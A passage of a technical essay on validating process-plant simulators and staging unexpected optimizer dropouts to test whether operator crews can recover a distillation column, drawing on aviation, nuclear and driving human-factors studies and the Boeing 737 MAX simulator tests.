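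Engineers can collect data missing from the records by running small tests on the live plant. With the column near 78%, they could freeze the optimizer's valves for two minutes and watch the level. It should rise by 3 points if the simulator's rate of 1.5 points a minute is right, and by 4 if the true rate is 2 points a minute. Either way, it would stay well below the trip at 90%. If each level reading is accurate to about half a point, one test would measure the rate only to within about 0.35 points a minute, so engineers would need to repeat it several times to distinguish between the two rates. They could also make a small step change in the drain valve's opening to measure how long the column takes to respond to a correction.

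This is a deliberate, very short dropout, so it needs an operator at the controls and an agreed level at which to stop. It wouldn't be sensible in the rainstorm state, where the crew would have only 4 minutes in total. Small steps also reveal only gradual behaviour near the starting point, so they wouldn't have shown that an argon column can suddenly dump its liquid.

To check behaviour further from familiar operating points, engineers can compare the simulator with a second model built independently by a different team. That team should preferably use different software and physical property data, since Emerson notes that changing the property data alone can dramatically change the results. The second model needs to cover only the equipment that affects the recovery. If it was not used to train the optimizer, it is also the better model to run the drill on. Agreement between the models is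 only moderate evidence that they are correct, because both teams may have worked from the same faulty drawing.

If the models disagree, engineers have to find out why before they test any crews. The NRC calls for a detailed engineering analysis when a new model contradicts an old one and no plant data exist. If the old model was wrong, plant staff have to consider whether training taught operators the wrong response.

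Expert review comes late in the order so that experts can examine the results of the other checks. They are good at noticing a variable that moves the wrong way or an alarm that should have sounded, but probably much worse at judging whether a level should rise at 1.5 or 2 points a minute in a state they have never seen.

Even people with direct experience of a condition may not be able to judge how well a simulator reproduces it. Schroeder and colleagues asked nine test pilots to compare four stall models with the real aircraft. Eight had stalled a 737 or its naval version, some hundreds of times. The pilots rated 13 statements about each model, and the ratings showed a statistically significant difference between models on only one, about how strongly the aircraft rolled. Nine pilots are too few to detect subtle differences, but a plant will rarely have even that many experts to ask.

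The tester should record the range in which the checks support the model. The National Energy Administration requires nuclear simulators to have limits of this kind and a way to alert the trainer when a run reaches them. For the column, the record should cover combinations of variables, since the model may be accurate when the level is high and when the steam flow is low, but not when both occur together. The recorded range also has to extend from the starting state to the limits and the safe end state, because the crew will take the plant through the states in between.

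If a run leaves the range over which the simulator has been checked and the crew then recovers the plant, the tester shouldn't count it as a pass, since the recovery may depend on an unchecked part of the model. A trip that occurs before the run leaves the range still counts as a failure. After retraining the optimizer, engineers need to check whether its new states are still within the range, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

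## Staging an unexpected handover

A crew entering a simulator room knows that something is about to go wrong. Simulator time is expensive, so instructors seldom use it for a quiet shift, and most operators have only been there to practise start-ups and failures. In the real control room, the same operators may have gone months without trouble from the optimizer.

Expecting a handover can change the test result even on an accurate simulator. In the hypothetical column, a typical crew takes 4 minutes to notice the rising level and can recover from a starting level of at most 66%. A crew that is waiting for the optimizer to fail might notice within a minute and recover from 70.5%. The tester would then approve starting levels above 66%, from which a typical crew on an ordinary night would trip the column.

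### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex. Within about a tenth of a second of a loud noise or bright flash, people blink, flinch and raise their shoulders, and if the threat persists, their heart rate and breathing speed up. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone perceives and what they expected. Either can occur without the other, as Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. A siren can startle an operator who knew a test was coming, and a level that rises slowly for no obvious reason can surprise an operator without startling them.

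Recovering from surprise can take longer because it requires thought. Landman and colleagues describe people as interpreting what they see within a "frame", a working idea of what is going on. When new information doesn't fit, they have to find another frame before they can choose the right procedure, and the frame they settle on may be wrong. The operators at Nanjing, who saw the controller make odd moves and left it running, were arguably still interpreting what they saw as a routine load change.

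Pilots report surprise much more often than startle. The main US database of aviation incident reports had 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle from 1994 to 2013, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*.

The newest experiment nevertheless found that only startle measurably slowed pilots' responses. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), Chen, Landman and colleagues had 26 pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulator. Six contained an event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a display going black, and two were ordinary. During each event, the pilots also heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. They answered about 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, while surprise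 had no separate effect.

That is weak evidence that surprise is harmless in a control room. Sorting odd numbers from even ones measures a person's spare attention, but the column's operators have to work out why a level is rising. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. They also note that the pilots knew there was no real threat, which probably weakened the startle. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters on a plant that gives the crew several minutes to respond, so a recovery test should focus on reproducing surprise.

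### Pilots who knew and pilots who didn't

Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, who all responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practised them in training. When the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Casner said that in ordinary drills "people know exactly what's coming and when". The experiment changed both the form of the emergency and its predictability, so it can't show how many of the pilots' difficulties came from surprise. A dropout in an optimizer-chosen state would similarly combine unfamiliarity with surprise.

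The stall study by Schroeder and colleagues, which compared simulator models, also included a surprise stall. The researchers told 45 airline pilots that they would fly an approach to Reagan National Airport on autopilot to get familiar with the simulator, and that they should expect to abandon the landing and climb away by hand. Before that point, at 2,100 feet, the simulator added a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds and the aircraft stalled. All 45 pilots agreed afterwards that the event had surprised them, and 37 of them strongly agreed.

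The pilots had just been briefed on the correct recovery. Its key step, after disconnecting the autopilot, is to push the nose down until the stall warning stops. Only 19 did that, and only 10 followed the whole procedure. But Schroeder and colleagues had no comparison group that expected the stall, and the pilots hadn't yet practised the technique in the simulator. Some might have made the same mistakes even if they had known the stall was coming.

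Landman and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half the pilots had the unexpected version first. To hide the unexpected stall, the researchers said that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about illusions of motion. They told the pilots to climb when they crossed a landmark and to notice how the climb felt. About five seconds before the landmark, they asked the pilots for a rating on a motion-sickness scale mounted low in the cockpit, and caused the stall while the pilots were looking at the scale.

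| | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of surprise, out of 10 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Pilots who pitched down first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who used the pitch trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average loss of altitude | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

Some of the extra two seconds must come from looking away from the displays. Looking away does not explain the change in technique as easily, and no pilot followed more of the procedure when surprised than when warned.

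However, every pilot recovered in both conditions, and none came close to a safety limit. Surprise therefore made no difference by a criterion that counts only whether the crew reached a safe state without crossing a limit. All 45 of Schroeder and colleagues' pilots recovered too, though one lost nearly 1,700 feet after starting about 1,950 feet above the ground. Surprise reduced the margin in both experiments, but it would have caused failures only if the pilots had started with less. So for the column, an unexpected dropout from 42% would probably give the same result as an expected one, while at 60% surprise could decide the outcome. A tester with few chances to surprise a crew should use them on states with moderate margins.

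No one can convert the seconds in these experiments into minutes on a plant. A stall develops in seconds and the correct response is a drilled movement, whereas an operator at a console has time to look around, ask a colleague and form a theory. That time might let the crew get over the surprise, or it might let them act on the wrong theory for ten minutes.

### After hours of watching

An operator who has been adjusting a valve every 15 minutes knows where it has been and how the column responded. An operator who has been watching an optimizer do this is what researchers call "out of the loop" and has to reconstruct that history from the trends.

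Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students to keep aircraft apart in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the automation separated conflicting aircraft by itself, while for the others it only highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether to act. In three half-hour scenarios, both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts without warning, and the students had to catch them.

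Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. The group with the simpler automation intervened more often in pairs that were not in conflict, so part of their speed may reflect a greater readiness to act. In both groups, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload was above their own average. Greater fatigue had the same effect in the group with the simpler automation, but no detectable effect in the other.

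The column would lose only about 0.3 points of level during a 12-second delay, but a distillation column changes more slowly than air traffic, and the delay could be much longer with a column. The automation in the experiment also failed on one conflict in five, so the students had more reason to watch it closely than operators who have seen an optimizer work for years.

### Does more automation make failure worse?

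The result fits the lumberjack model, named after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. In a meta-analysis of 18 studies, more automation was associated with better routine performance and less work for the operator, but also with a poorer grasp of the situation and worse performance when the automation failed. Few of those studies used professional operators on realistic equipment.

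Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the degree-of-automation trade-off model in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures on a full-scope simulator while a computer system did varying amounts of the work. Contrary to the model, more automation improved the crews' situation awareness. It had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with a failure.

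Defenders of the model objected that the failure was in the wrong system, because a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close while the automated procedures kept working normally. Automation that helps people handle faults could well improve their response to a fault elsewhere, but that is little evidence of what happens when the automation itself stops.

They also criticised the measure of awareness, because operators had to say how important various plant readings were at that moment, and a well-trained operator might know that without knowing the readings themselves. They added that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did get worse with more automation.

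Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated two of these points in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018. They acknowledged that differences between scenarios might have hidden an effect and that the awareness measure was unfamiliar. They answered that similar experiments in the same laboratory had detected the expected effects, and that the measure had responded to changes of scenario and worked well in another experiment. This makes it less likely that the methods were too insensitive to detect an effect. It doesn't answer the objection about which system failed, and that objection matters most for a recovery test.

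The slides also describe an exploratory experiment from 2009 that is closer to a takeover. Automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators, who weren't used to automation running the whole plant, stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when a crew had lost control of the situation and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. That is mildly reassuring about professional crews, although the experiment had no comparison group with less automation.

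A plant could settle the question for its own optimizer by comparing two groups of crews. One group would supervise the optimizer for an hour before it drops out. The other would enter the optimizer's recommendations by hand for the same hour, as Yokkaichi's operators did at first. If the operators accept the recommendations, both groups reach the same state, so a difference in their recoveries would come from having been out of the loop. An hour can't reproduce the loss of skill that builds up over years, so the test would include that loss only if the operators already had it.

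### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

The Boeing 737 MAX provides a lesson about staging. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

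Boeing had run simulator tests to check that pilots could cope if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined these tests in its September 2019 safety recommendation report, ASR-19-01. To create the fault, Boeing made the simulated stabilizer move at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever had caused it.

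The tests therefore didn't include a false sensor reading, which on the real aircraft can also set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree, and the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column. On both accident flights, the stick shaker started around take-off, before MCAS had moved the stabilizer. The pilots faced what looked like several problems at once, only one of which was the moving stabilizer.

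Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and promptly correct it with the controls and, if necessary, a memorised procedure. The NTSB compared this assumption with what the crews did on the two accident flights and on an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew of the earlier flight eventually cut off power to the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider all the alerts and indications that might accompany such a failure.

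The equivalent shortcut in a recovery test is to freeze the optimizer's valves and start timing the crew. This reproduces the plant's movement but not the other effects of the failure. If a failed server stops the column's optimizer, the same failure might also blank the energy display, freeze several calculated readings and raise a communication alarm for every controller the server wrote to. If a power dip stopped the server, some pumps may have tripped as well. A crew that needs 19 minutes instead of 16 because it has to sort through all this can recover only from starting levels up to 61.5%, down from 66%.

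The tester should introduce the cause and let the effects follow. To stage wrong steering, the tester should corrupt the sensor's signal at its source, so that the operator's screen, the alarms, the optimizer and any interlock that uses the sensor all receive the same false value.

Server and network failures are harder to stage because a training simulator may not model them. Engineers can switch off the server on a test system and record the alarms, or use the alarm log from a real dropout, then program the simulator to reproduce the same messages in the same order. This could take days for each cause. A plant that can't do this for every cause should probably start with the one that produces the most alarms.

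### Ways to hide the event

If every session begins with a failure, crews will arrive ready for one. The tester can instead let the crew take over the shift as usual and supervise the optimizer until it drops out at a random time, for example 20 to 90 minutes later. The instructor shouldn't know the time either, since operators notice when an instructor stops chatting and picks up a pen. The simulator can choose the time and trigger the dropout automatically.

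The crew may change the plant during the wait, so it is no longer in the chosen state when the dropout comes. The tester then has to wait until the optimizer brings the plant back to that state, or record that the run started from a different one.

Sessions without an event, such as Chen and colleagues' two ordinary flights, also show how often crews take over when nothing is wrong. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues had to discard 2.5% of the trials in a driving experiment because the driver took over before the failure began. On a plant, a crew that takes over unnecessarily gives up a working optimizer in a state the crew may not be able to hold.

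Both methods use a lot of simulator time. Suppose the tester wants 40 dropouts, and each recovery takes half an hour:

| Plan | Sessions | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at the start of every session | 40 | 20 hours |
| Dropout after 20 to 90 quiet minutes | 40 | 57 hours |
| The same, with a third of the sessions uneventful | 60 | 85 hours |

The last plan takes more than four times as long as the first and requires two or three operators to be off shift throughout. Even then, it simulates a year without trouble poorly, because the quiet period lasts only an hour.

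**Events inside routine training.** A crew comes in for its annual practice at starting up a neighbouring unit while the optimizer runs the column in the background, and the optimizer drops out in the middle of the start-up. This costs little because the plant was already paying for the session. It also gives the operators a convincing reason to think about something else, as the supposed familiarization flight did for Schroeder and colleagues' pilots. But the dropout spoils the start-up practice. The second task also takes up the crew's attention, so the tester should choose one that operators really do while the optimizer is running, or the test will be harder than a handover in the real plant.

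Decoys are problems unrelated to the optimizer, such as a pump trip on another unit or a faulty gas detector. After a few of them, the crew can't assume that an odd reading means the test has begun. Decoys can also hide unavoidable clues. Chen and colleagues needed pilots to be doing the number task when an event occurred, so the task could have warned them that an event was coming. To prevent this, four scenarios also included the task at times when nothing happened. But each decoy takes time, and one that disturbs the column changes the state the tester meant to use.

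**Varying the failure.** Mole and colleagues needed repeated trials to measure how much drivers vary, but worried that drivers would learn to recognise the failures. They therefore mixed six repetitions of each of four standard steering faults with 24 faults that occurred only once. A plant has too few crews for a test on this scale, but testers can still vary the cause and time of the dropout and the plant's state when it happens.

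The tester also has to decide whether the failure comes with a warning, and this should match the plant. If the optimizer drops out, the crew should get the real alarm, with its real wording and sound. If it steers the plant wrongly, no alarm should go off until a reading crosses a limit. An instructor who tells the crew that the optimizer has failed gives them a warning that nobody would give them on a real shift.

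Driving research has mostly studied takeovers that come with a warning, and even then the times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis in which the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Such studies usually stop timing at the driver's first deliberate use of the controls, so they measure only the beginning of a recovery.

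When a failure is silent, drivers can respond within a second or two if the car is obviously leaving the road, but they react more slowly if it drifts gently. In about 14% of the trials that Mole and colleagues kept, the driver still hadn't taken over when the 15-second trial ended. Plant crews will also miss some silent faults, and those runs won't show how well the crew would have diagnosed the fault. The tester can find out by running the failure again with an alarm.

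### Consent, debriefing and talk between crews

In a surprise test, the tester must withhold information and sometimes mislead people. Landman and colleagues' pilots heard a false account of the experiment's second half, though they gave written consent and an ethics committee approved the experiment. An operator whose employer runs the test is less free to refuse than a laboratory volunteer.

One solution is for operators to consent in advance to being surprised. Plant managers tell everyone that some simulator sessions over the next year will contain unannounced events, that instructors may hold back or disguise the purpose of a session, and that anyone can stop a run or decline to take part. Managers should also promise in writing to keep individual results out of personnel files, because otherwise operators have good reason to warn each other. The notice reduces the surprise a little,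 but an event at some point in the next year is much harder to prepare for than one this afternoon.

Surprise tests of this kind belong only on the simulator. On the live plant, a crew that responds badly could cause a real accident.

The instructor should debrief the crew before it leaves and explain what was false and what was real, because someone who has just spent half an hour with a false level reading may distrust the real instrument on the next shift. The instructor should also ask the crew members whether they had expected a failure, what had made them suspicious and whether anyone had told them about the test. If a crew knew what was coming, the tester should count its run with the expected handovers.

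But a full debriefing also gives the crew details that would help colleagues who haven't been tested yet. Shift crews meet at every handover, so the details could reach the whole plant within a day or two. The tester can postpone the parts of the debriefing that don't affect safety and ask crews to keep the details to themselves until a fixed date. The tester can also test all the crews within a few days and give each a different combination of cause and state, so that a leak is less useful. However, different combinations make the crews harder to compare. If the comparison matters more, the tester can give every crew the same event and rely on testing them quickly.

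### How often a crew can be surprised

After a crew has experienced one unexpected optimizer dropout, somebody will check the optimizer first the next time a level rises slowly in the simulator. That may eliminate the 4 minutes of detection and part of the 6 minutes of diagnosis. The tester can't undo this by changing the state or the time of the dropout, because the crew has learned to expect the optimizer to fail in these sessions.

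Experiments with pilots suggest that a good cover story or a new kind of failure can surprise people again. Half of the pilots in Landman and colleagues' study had already been through the expected stall when the unexpected one came, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the others. Chen and colleagues' pilots faced six different events within about two hours and still gave them average surprise ratings between 3.4 and 4.3 out of 5.

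But Landman and colleagues' story worked because the pilots believed the stalls were over, and it would be unlikely to fool them a second time. Chen and colleagues never repeated an event. Tests of optimizer dropouts have to repeat them, so it is probably safest to assume that each crew can be fully surprised by one only once. Five crews would then provide about five fully unexpected runs, which severely limits the statistics.

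Each crew's first dropout should therefore be unexpected and start from a state the tester particularly wants to know about. Later runs can be announced and cover the other states. They show what a prepared crew can do, and a state that a prepared crew can't recover from doesn't need a surprise test. Some of the surprise may return after a year or so of uneventful shifts, especially if new operators have joined.

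## Selecting crews and measuring their performance

If the tester uses a plant's few unexpected optimizer dropouts on volunteers, or on crews picked by the most respected supervisors, the results will overstate how well the plant's usual crews perform.

### Whole crews from the real roster

The tester should use whole crews in their normal roles. One operator may notice a rising level while another is on the telephone, and a supervisor may order a shutdown while an operator is still trying to save the unit. A test of single operators, like the drill built after the Nanjing accident, can't include such situations.

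The final validation of the control room at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor, is a good model to follow (Leitner and Miller, 2022, *Human Factors Assessment of a new control room system*). Six licensed crews took part in 2019. Each had a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor, and could call in a safety engineer. Three crews ran each of the four scenarios, which lasted three to six hours, for a total of 12 trials, two per crew. The crews didn't know which scenario they would get, and they promised in writing not to discuss the trials.

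Researchers sometimes replace the supervisor with one of their own team. In *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned formerly licensed operators to two roles and had an experimenter play the senior operator. They did this because real crews can succeed in many different ways, which makes runs hard to compare. This design is sensible for a study of workload, but in a recovery test it would remove the person who decides whether to hold the plant or shut it down, and it would separate people who are used to working together.

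To get a fair sample, the tester can pick random dates from the next three months' roster and test whoever is due to work, including anyone covering for a colleague on holiday. A plant with only a few crews should test all of them.

Recent hires need special attention because some have seldom or never run the unit by hand. Suppose that 30% of a plant's operators joined after the optimizer was installed and that two operators run the column. If the roster mixes people at random, both will be recent hires on 9% of shifts, and a random sample of six crews would have a 57% chance of including no such pair. The tester should deliberately include such a pair and give its result a 9% weight when estimating the plant's average, as with rare plant states.

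The tester should also record when each operator last ran the unit by hand. Years of service are a poor substitute, since an operator with 20 years' experience may not have run it by hand in the last four.

### Students as substitutes

Operators are expensive and hard to release from their shifts, so researchers have tried using students. The NRC has compared students with operators in a simulator programme that it has run since 2012. The programme's latest volume, *Differences Between Hard Panel and Glass Top Simulator Ergonomics, Workload, and Usability* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), compares two kinds of simulator.

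*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed three of the programme's studies. In two of them, 71 students and 18 experienced operators used the same simulator to check the state of controls, watch gauges for changes and operate valves. They then rated how demanding the tasks were on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index. Neither these ratings nor heart and brain measurements differed significantly between the groups. Lin and colleagues concluded that trained novices can stand in for experts in identifying human factors problems.

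That conclusion doesn't extend to recovery. The researchers had simplified the panels and procedures so that students would find the work about as demanding as operators do, but two groups can find a task equally demanding and still differ in how well they do it. With only 18 operators, the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference.

In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) used students only for tasks that require a practised skill or a written rule. They excluded "knowledge-based" tasks, in which an operator has to reason from an understanding of the plant. Working out why a column is drifting away from a state that no procedure covers is a knowledge-based task, and may well be the hardest part of the recovery.

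One of their results suggests that, at least for routine tasks, experience of the particular plant matters more than general experience. Student employees who had each been through about 30 sessions outperformed the former operators and found the work less demanding. But the only former operator who had worked at the plant the simulator was based on did as well as the student employees. Operators from other types of reactor struggled most, and made mistakes with indicator colours and switch directions. A tester therefore shouldn't borrow crews from a sister plant. The mistakes also suggest that experienced operators could do badly in an optimizer-chosen state by making moves that were right at the old operating point.

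Students did worse than operators in an experiment from Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University. In *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) tested 36 operators from Korean nuclear plants and 36 nuclear engineering students on two simulators, and counted departures from the procedures as errors.

| | Simpler simulator | More complex simulator |
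|---|---|---|
| Students' error rate | 0.95% | 1.68% |
| Operators' error rate | 0.59% | 0.51% |

The students made about 1.6 times as many errors as the operators on the simpler simulator and 3.3 times as many on the more complex one. The operators' error rate didn't change significantly between the two. Since a recovery test needs a high-fidelity simulator, students would probably make the plant look less recoverable than it is, by an amount that nobody could correct for.

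Students are still useful for rehearsing the test, because a scenario can surprise each crew only once. Rehearsals can reveal that an alarm sounds at the wrong moment or that a restored state isn't steady before a crew sees the scenario.

### Measures that decide and measures that explain

*Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* (Boring, Joe and colleagues, 2015) found no standard metrics for satisfactory use of a new control system, so a plant has to choose its own. At Olkiluoto, the validation team fixed its success criteria in advance and made task performance the main one. In every scenario, the crew had to avoid causing an unforeseen escalation, damage to major equipment or a relevant delay.

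For the hypothetical column, the pass should depend on recovery alone, which the tester can read from the simulator's log.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | True level and end state in the log | Decides the pass |
| Peak excursion | Highest true level | Shows how close a pass came to failing |
| Time to notice | First remark about the level or first look at its trend | Explains |
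| Time to disengage | Moment the crew switches off an optimizer that is steering wrongly | Explains |
| Time to stabilise | Moment the level stops rising | Explains |
| Wrong actions | Moves that made the state worse | Explains, except that bypassing an interlock fails the run |
| Alarms | Number that sound, and the crew's response to each | Explains |
| Awareness | Crew's account of the plant compared with the log | Explains |
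| Workload | Ratings and physiological measurements | Explains |

Peak excursion is the most informative of the other measures. A crew that lets the level reach 89% passes, but engineers should investigate the run as they would a near miss in the plant.

An operator can notice something well before touching a control. When the NRC had participants watch a gauge and report when it crossed a set threshold, some of the former operators waited 30 to 45 seconds after the crossing before reporting it, apparently to make sure the reading was stable. The simulator's log would record this wait as slow detection, even though it is good practice. The tester therefore needs sound recordings and preferably eye tracking.

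**Wrong actions.** The Olkiluoto team compared each crew's actions with an expected path derived from the operating manual. It didn't count deliberate departures from the manual as errors, and it graded the severity of errors that the crew failed to detect and correct. An optimizer-chosen state may have no expected path, but the tester can instead judge an action by its effect. To do so, the tester loads a snapshot from just before the action and runs the simulator with and without it. If opening the steam valve cuts the time to a trip from 12 minutes to 9, it was a wrong action. The crew may still have had a good reason for it, such as a false reading, which is also worth knowing.

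The number of alarms mostly reflects the plant's state and how engineers have set the alarm limits. A crew that starts with the plant close to a limit will set off more alarms even if it does everything right. How the crew responds to the alarms is more informative about its performance, particularly if it silences the one important alarm along with 20 others.

Leitner and Miller had more trouble measuring operators' awareness of the plant's state than with any other measure. Their team stopped each simulation three times, sent the crew to another room and asked each operator to pick the three relevant process parameters from a list of six. The team also asked operators what their next task was. Some named an aim, such as raising power to 5%, and others named the next valve they would open. Both answers were correct, but the team couldn't tell whether the operators understood the situation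 the same way. Stopping the simulation slightly later could also have changed some of the answers.

A pause would do more harm in a 20-minute recovery, because it would give the crew time to think and a list of parameters might point to the cause. The Olkiluoto team also used a less disruptive method, in which a routine event, such as a call from management, prompted the crew to report the plant's status. For the column, the shift manager could phone ten minutes after every dropout and ask what was happening. The call would take some of the crew's time, but a real manager would probably make it.

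**Workload.** A low workload rating can mean that the crew has the plant under control or that nobody has noticed the problem yet. It can also be an underestimate. When the NRC reanalysed part of its data, it found that both students and operators had rated their workload lower than their physiological measurements suggested. Hughes and colleagues found that a single index rarely gives an adequate picture of workload. One of their indices, a rating that operators gave aloud, did not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The researchers suspected that the operators had felt judged by the colleagues who could hear them.

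More automation doesn't reliably reduce workload either. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up responses in some situations but increased workload in others, especially during simpler tasks.

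### When raters disagree

The simulator's log shows whether the column tripped, but people have to judge when a crew noticed the problem and whether it understood the cause. One rater might count a crew member saying "that's a bit high" as noticing, while another might not count it until someone opens the trend display.

At Olkiluoto, a human factors expert and a simulator trainer watched each crew member and discussed any discrepancies until they agreed. This pairing is useful because the trainer will recognise a bad valve move and the human factors expert may notice that nobody acknowledged an order. But a discussion can favour the more senior or more stubborn rater, and the agreed result doesn't show how doubtful the judgement was. Raters should record their judgements separately before they talk, and the tester should keep these records along with the agreed result.

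Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is. Suppose that two raters review 100 valve moves and each marks 10 as wrong, but only 4 of these are the same. They agree on 88 moves, because neither marked 84 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had marked 10 moves at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since kappa is 0.33, the tester should tighten the definition of a wrong move before drawing conclusions from the counts.

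Raters may also judge a crew more harshly if they know it tripped the column. A second pair of raters can avoid this by rating recordings that stop before the outcome. The trainers who taught a crew shouldn't be its only raters, because a poor result would also reflect on them.

### Faster actions with nearly the same outcome

The formaldehyde-plant experiment shows why the pass criterion should not be a time. A preprint by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, and the later journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report on the same 47 participants, who were graduate students in chemical engineering. (Both versions give group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.)

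Each participant ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Everyone had alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had a panel that showed the likely fault and the relevant steps, both identified by a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge. If a step required an exact control setting, a reinforcement learning agent calculated it. The panel showed this value only if it fell within the range that the probabilistic model rated suitable, and the participant decided whether to enter it.

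The three scenarios lasted 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. If the pressure fell too far, air could enter the tank and form a flammable mixture.
- The tank's main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to slow the fall in pressure.
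- A temperature control failed in the heat recovery section and set off a flood of alarms. Adjusting the cooling water didn't solve the problem, so a field operator had to fix it on site while the participant kept the reactor from overheating.

The group with AI support was quicker to take its first control action, finish its corrections and clear the critical alarm. It also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. According to Abbas and colleagues, the groups were also nearly equal in their success at preventing or clearing the alarm.

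Awareness scores were lower with AI support, even though both abstracts mention increased awareness. The scores came from questionnaires, so they may partly reflect how confident people felt. One participant in the AI group had better awareness than another but worse consequences, which shows that the two measures can diverge.

"Overall performance" was better without the AI in the preprint but better with it in the journal version. Both versions define the measure as bands of recovery time, which was shorter with the AI, so the journal version is more plausible. A tester who had chosen this score as the pass criterion could have reached either verdict from the same experiment.

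Abbas and colleagues also report that participants with AI support found it hard to recover the plant during the alarm flood. This may partly explain why faster actions didn't lead to better outcomes, since participants couldn't control part of the repair. Both versions average each person's results over the three scenarios, which could also hide an improvement in one scenario. With about two dozen people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference in outcomes.

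Faster action doesn't always help much on the column either. Suppose a new display reduced a typical crew's time required from 16 minutes to 13, with the same relative spread between crews. At a starting level of 60%, recoverability would rise from 77% to about 92%. At 42% it would rise by only about one percentage point, because nearly every crew already recovers, and at 78% it would rise from 1% to only 5%. A tester who measured only the crews' times would report the same three-minute improvement in all three cases.

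### Separating the state from everything else

Leitner and Miller's "control room system" consisted of the trained crew, the operating manual and the screens and controls. A recovery drill tests all of these together, along with the plant's state. That is the right test for deciding whether the optimizer may hold the plant in that state with its current people and procedures. But if a crew trips the column from the very-low-steam state, the tester can't tell whether the state was too strange, the crew was weak or the procedure was bad.

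Each crew should also recover from a familiar state, such as the column's old operating point at 60%, with the same fault and about the same time available. Engineers can temporarily restrict the optimizer to that point, so that the crew supervises the optimizer and loses it in the same way in both runs. They should also check that the simulated operator used for screening performs equally well from both states. If it doesn't, one state is physically harder to recover from, and a difference between the runs would not be due to unfamiliarity alone.

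Half of the crews should start with the familiar state and half with the low-steam state, because crews usually do better the second time, when they have practised and expect a dropout.

The results below are invented. They show how many minutes after the dropout each crew diagnosed the problem. A crew then needs 3 minutes to act and the column another 3 to respond, so the crew recovers the plant only if it diagnoses the problem within 14 minutes.

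| Crew | First run | Familiar state | Low-steam state | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 8, recovered | 11, recovered | 3 |
| B | Low steam | 8, recovered | 13, recovered | 5 |
| C | Familiar | 12, recovered | 15, tripped | 3 |
| D | Low steam | 10, recovered | 17, tripped | 7 |
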